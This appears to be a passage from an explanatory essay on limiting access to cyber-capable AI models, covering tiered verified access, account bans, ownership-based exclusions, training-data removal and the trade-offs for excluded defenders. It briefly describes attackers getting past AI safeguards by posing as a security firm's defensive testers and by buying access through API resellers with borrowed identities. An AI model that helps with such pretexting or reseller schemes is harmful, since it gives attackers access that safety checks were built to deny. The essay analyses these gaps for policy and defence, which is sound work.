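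By August, most of the difference between access levels came at the highest level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. With ordinary access, GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them. At the first level of approved access, Daybreak Blue, it completed only 2.0 percent, because the model itself still refused. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available only at the higher level, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent.

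These figures show how much power the highest level gives an approved user, and so how much damage one wrong approval could do. The figures don't include how many criminals the checks kept out or how many honest applicants OpenAI turned away. A student who finds flaws as a hobby may have no employer to vouch for the work, and a researcher in a repressive country may not want to give identity documents to a foreign company.

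Anthropic has a similar program for its Opus models. People whose defensive work keeps triggering the safeguards can apply for verification, but the program doesn't cover the stronger Fable models.

### Bans and borders

Account bans are the closest parallel to blocking a spammer, since they are based on what a user has done. They can also reduce *n* in the formula. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the company bans an account after five flagged attempts, that account has only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding. But a criminal who can open 20 accounts is back to 100 attempts.

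Account bans can come too late. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

Rules that exclude companies by country or ownership apply before anyone has misbehaved. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in places where it doesn't sell its services, such as China, wherever the companies operate. Because the rule covers a whole class, a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore can't avoid the ban by behaving well, and verifying its identity only confirms that it belongs to the excluded group.

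The argument for this rule is that a government can force companies under its control to hand over technology or share their access, so a company's good conduct so far is weak evidence of how it will act in future. However, Anthropic also said in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. This suggests that determined users got around the regional restrictions. The restrictions probably keep out the games studio more reliably than they keep out a state-backed laboratory.

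### Removing the ability

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, took a different approach because it planned to publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) linked the decision to growing concern about AI-assisted attacks.

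The removal reduced the model's ability, but its score was still more than twice its predecessor's. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining ability, since skill with code also helps a model work out how to break it. The change also affects all users equally, so a hospital's security team gets the same weakened model as the gang attacking the hospital.

Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't see their requests, ban them or correct a mistake, so behavioural filtering can't work. The decision to publish is the maker's last chance to control who uses the model. Users can also train the model further on material that was left out of its training data.

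### Attackers who go around the checks

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

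A reseller opens accounts, perhaps with stolen or borrowed identities, and sells access to people who couldn't or wouldn't pass the checks. A criminal's request then reaches the AI company under a verified customer's name. OpenAI requires individuals in its Daybreak program to use hardware security keys, which makes their accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop a customer from willingly selling access. An AI company can still look for suspicious conduct, such as one account working on dozens of unrelated projects around the clock. Identity checks therefore need behavioural filters behind them, as email authentication does.

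The NCSC's account doesn't show how many attacks used resold access and how many used open models. It also doesn't show that the restrictions are useless, and attackers may be using open models because the checks keep them away from better ones. The agency saw no new kinds of weakness and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect, although attacks using future tools may be harder to detect.

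### The case for a class restriction, and the reply

A rule that minimises expected harm can justify shutting out a group that is almost entirely innocent. Suppose one successful attack does 100,000 times as much harm as refusing a lawful user. Refusing everyone in a group then does less harm than serving them if more than about one member in 100,000 would carry out such an attack. No company can be sure that the general public is below that threshold, but it might be sure of 200 organisations it has vetted. The company may not be able to tell attackers from lawful users by their requests, and if it waits for bad conduct before refusing anyone, it accepts the first disaster.

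This calculation assumes that refusing an attacker prevents the attack. If nine in ten refused attackers do the same damage with another model, refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold rises to about one in 10,000. Open models are already a partial substitute. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited a safety evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. A restriction therefore helps less over time, and its supporters have to show that defenders are using the head start.

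Excluded defenders also object that refusing them can itself cause attacks. If the maintainer of a widely used program can't get the best tool, a flaw that the tool would have found may remain unfixed. A false positive then harms everyone who relies on the program, which makes the ratio of 100,000 to one far too high.

O'Shei, a developer who teaches programming in Paris, raised this concern when OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber in November 2026. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. O'Shei accepted that restricting the model was practical and welcomed the head start. But he pointed out that large companies depend on open-source projects with no corporate security budget, whose maintainers will be "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools".

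AI companies have tried to meet part of this objection. Glasswing partners can scan open-source code, and OpenAI said in April that it had offered free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects. This helps maintainers whose projects they choose to scan, but it does less for the maintainer of a small component that nobody has listed as critical, who may first learn of a flaw when an attacker with an open model exploits it.
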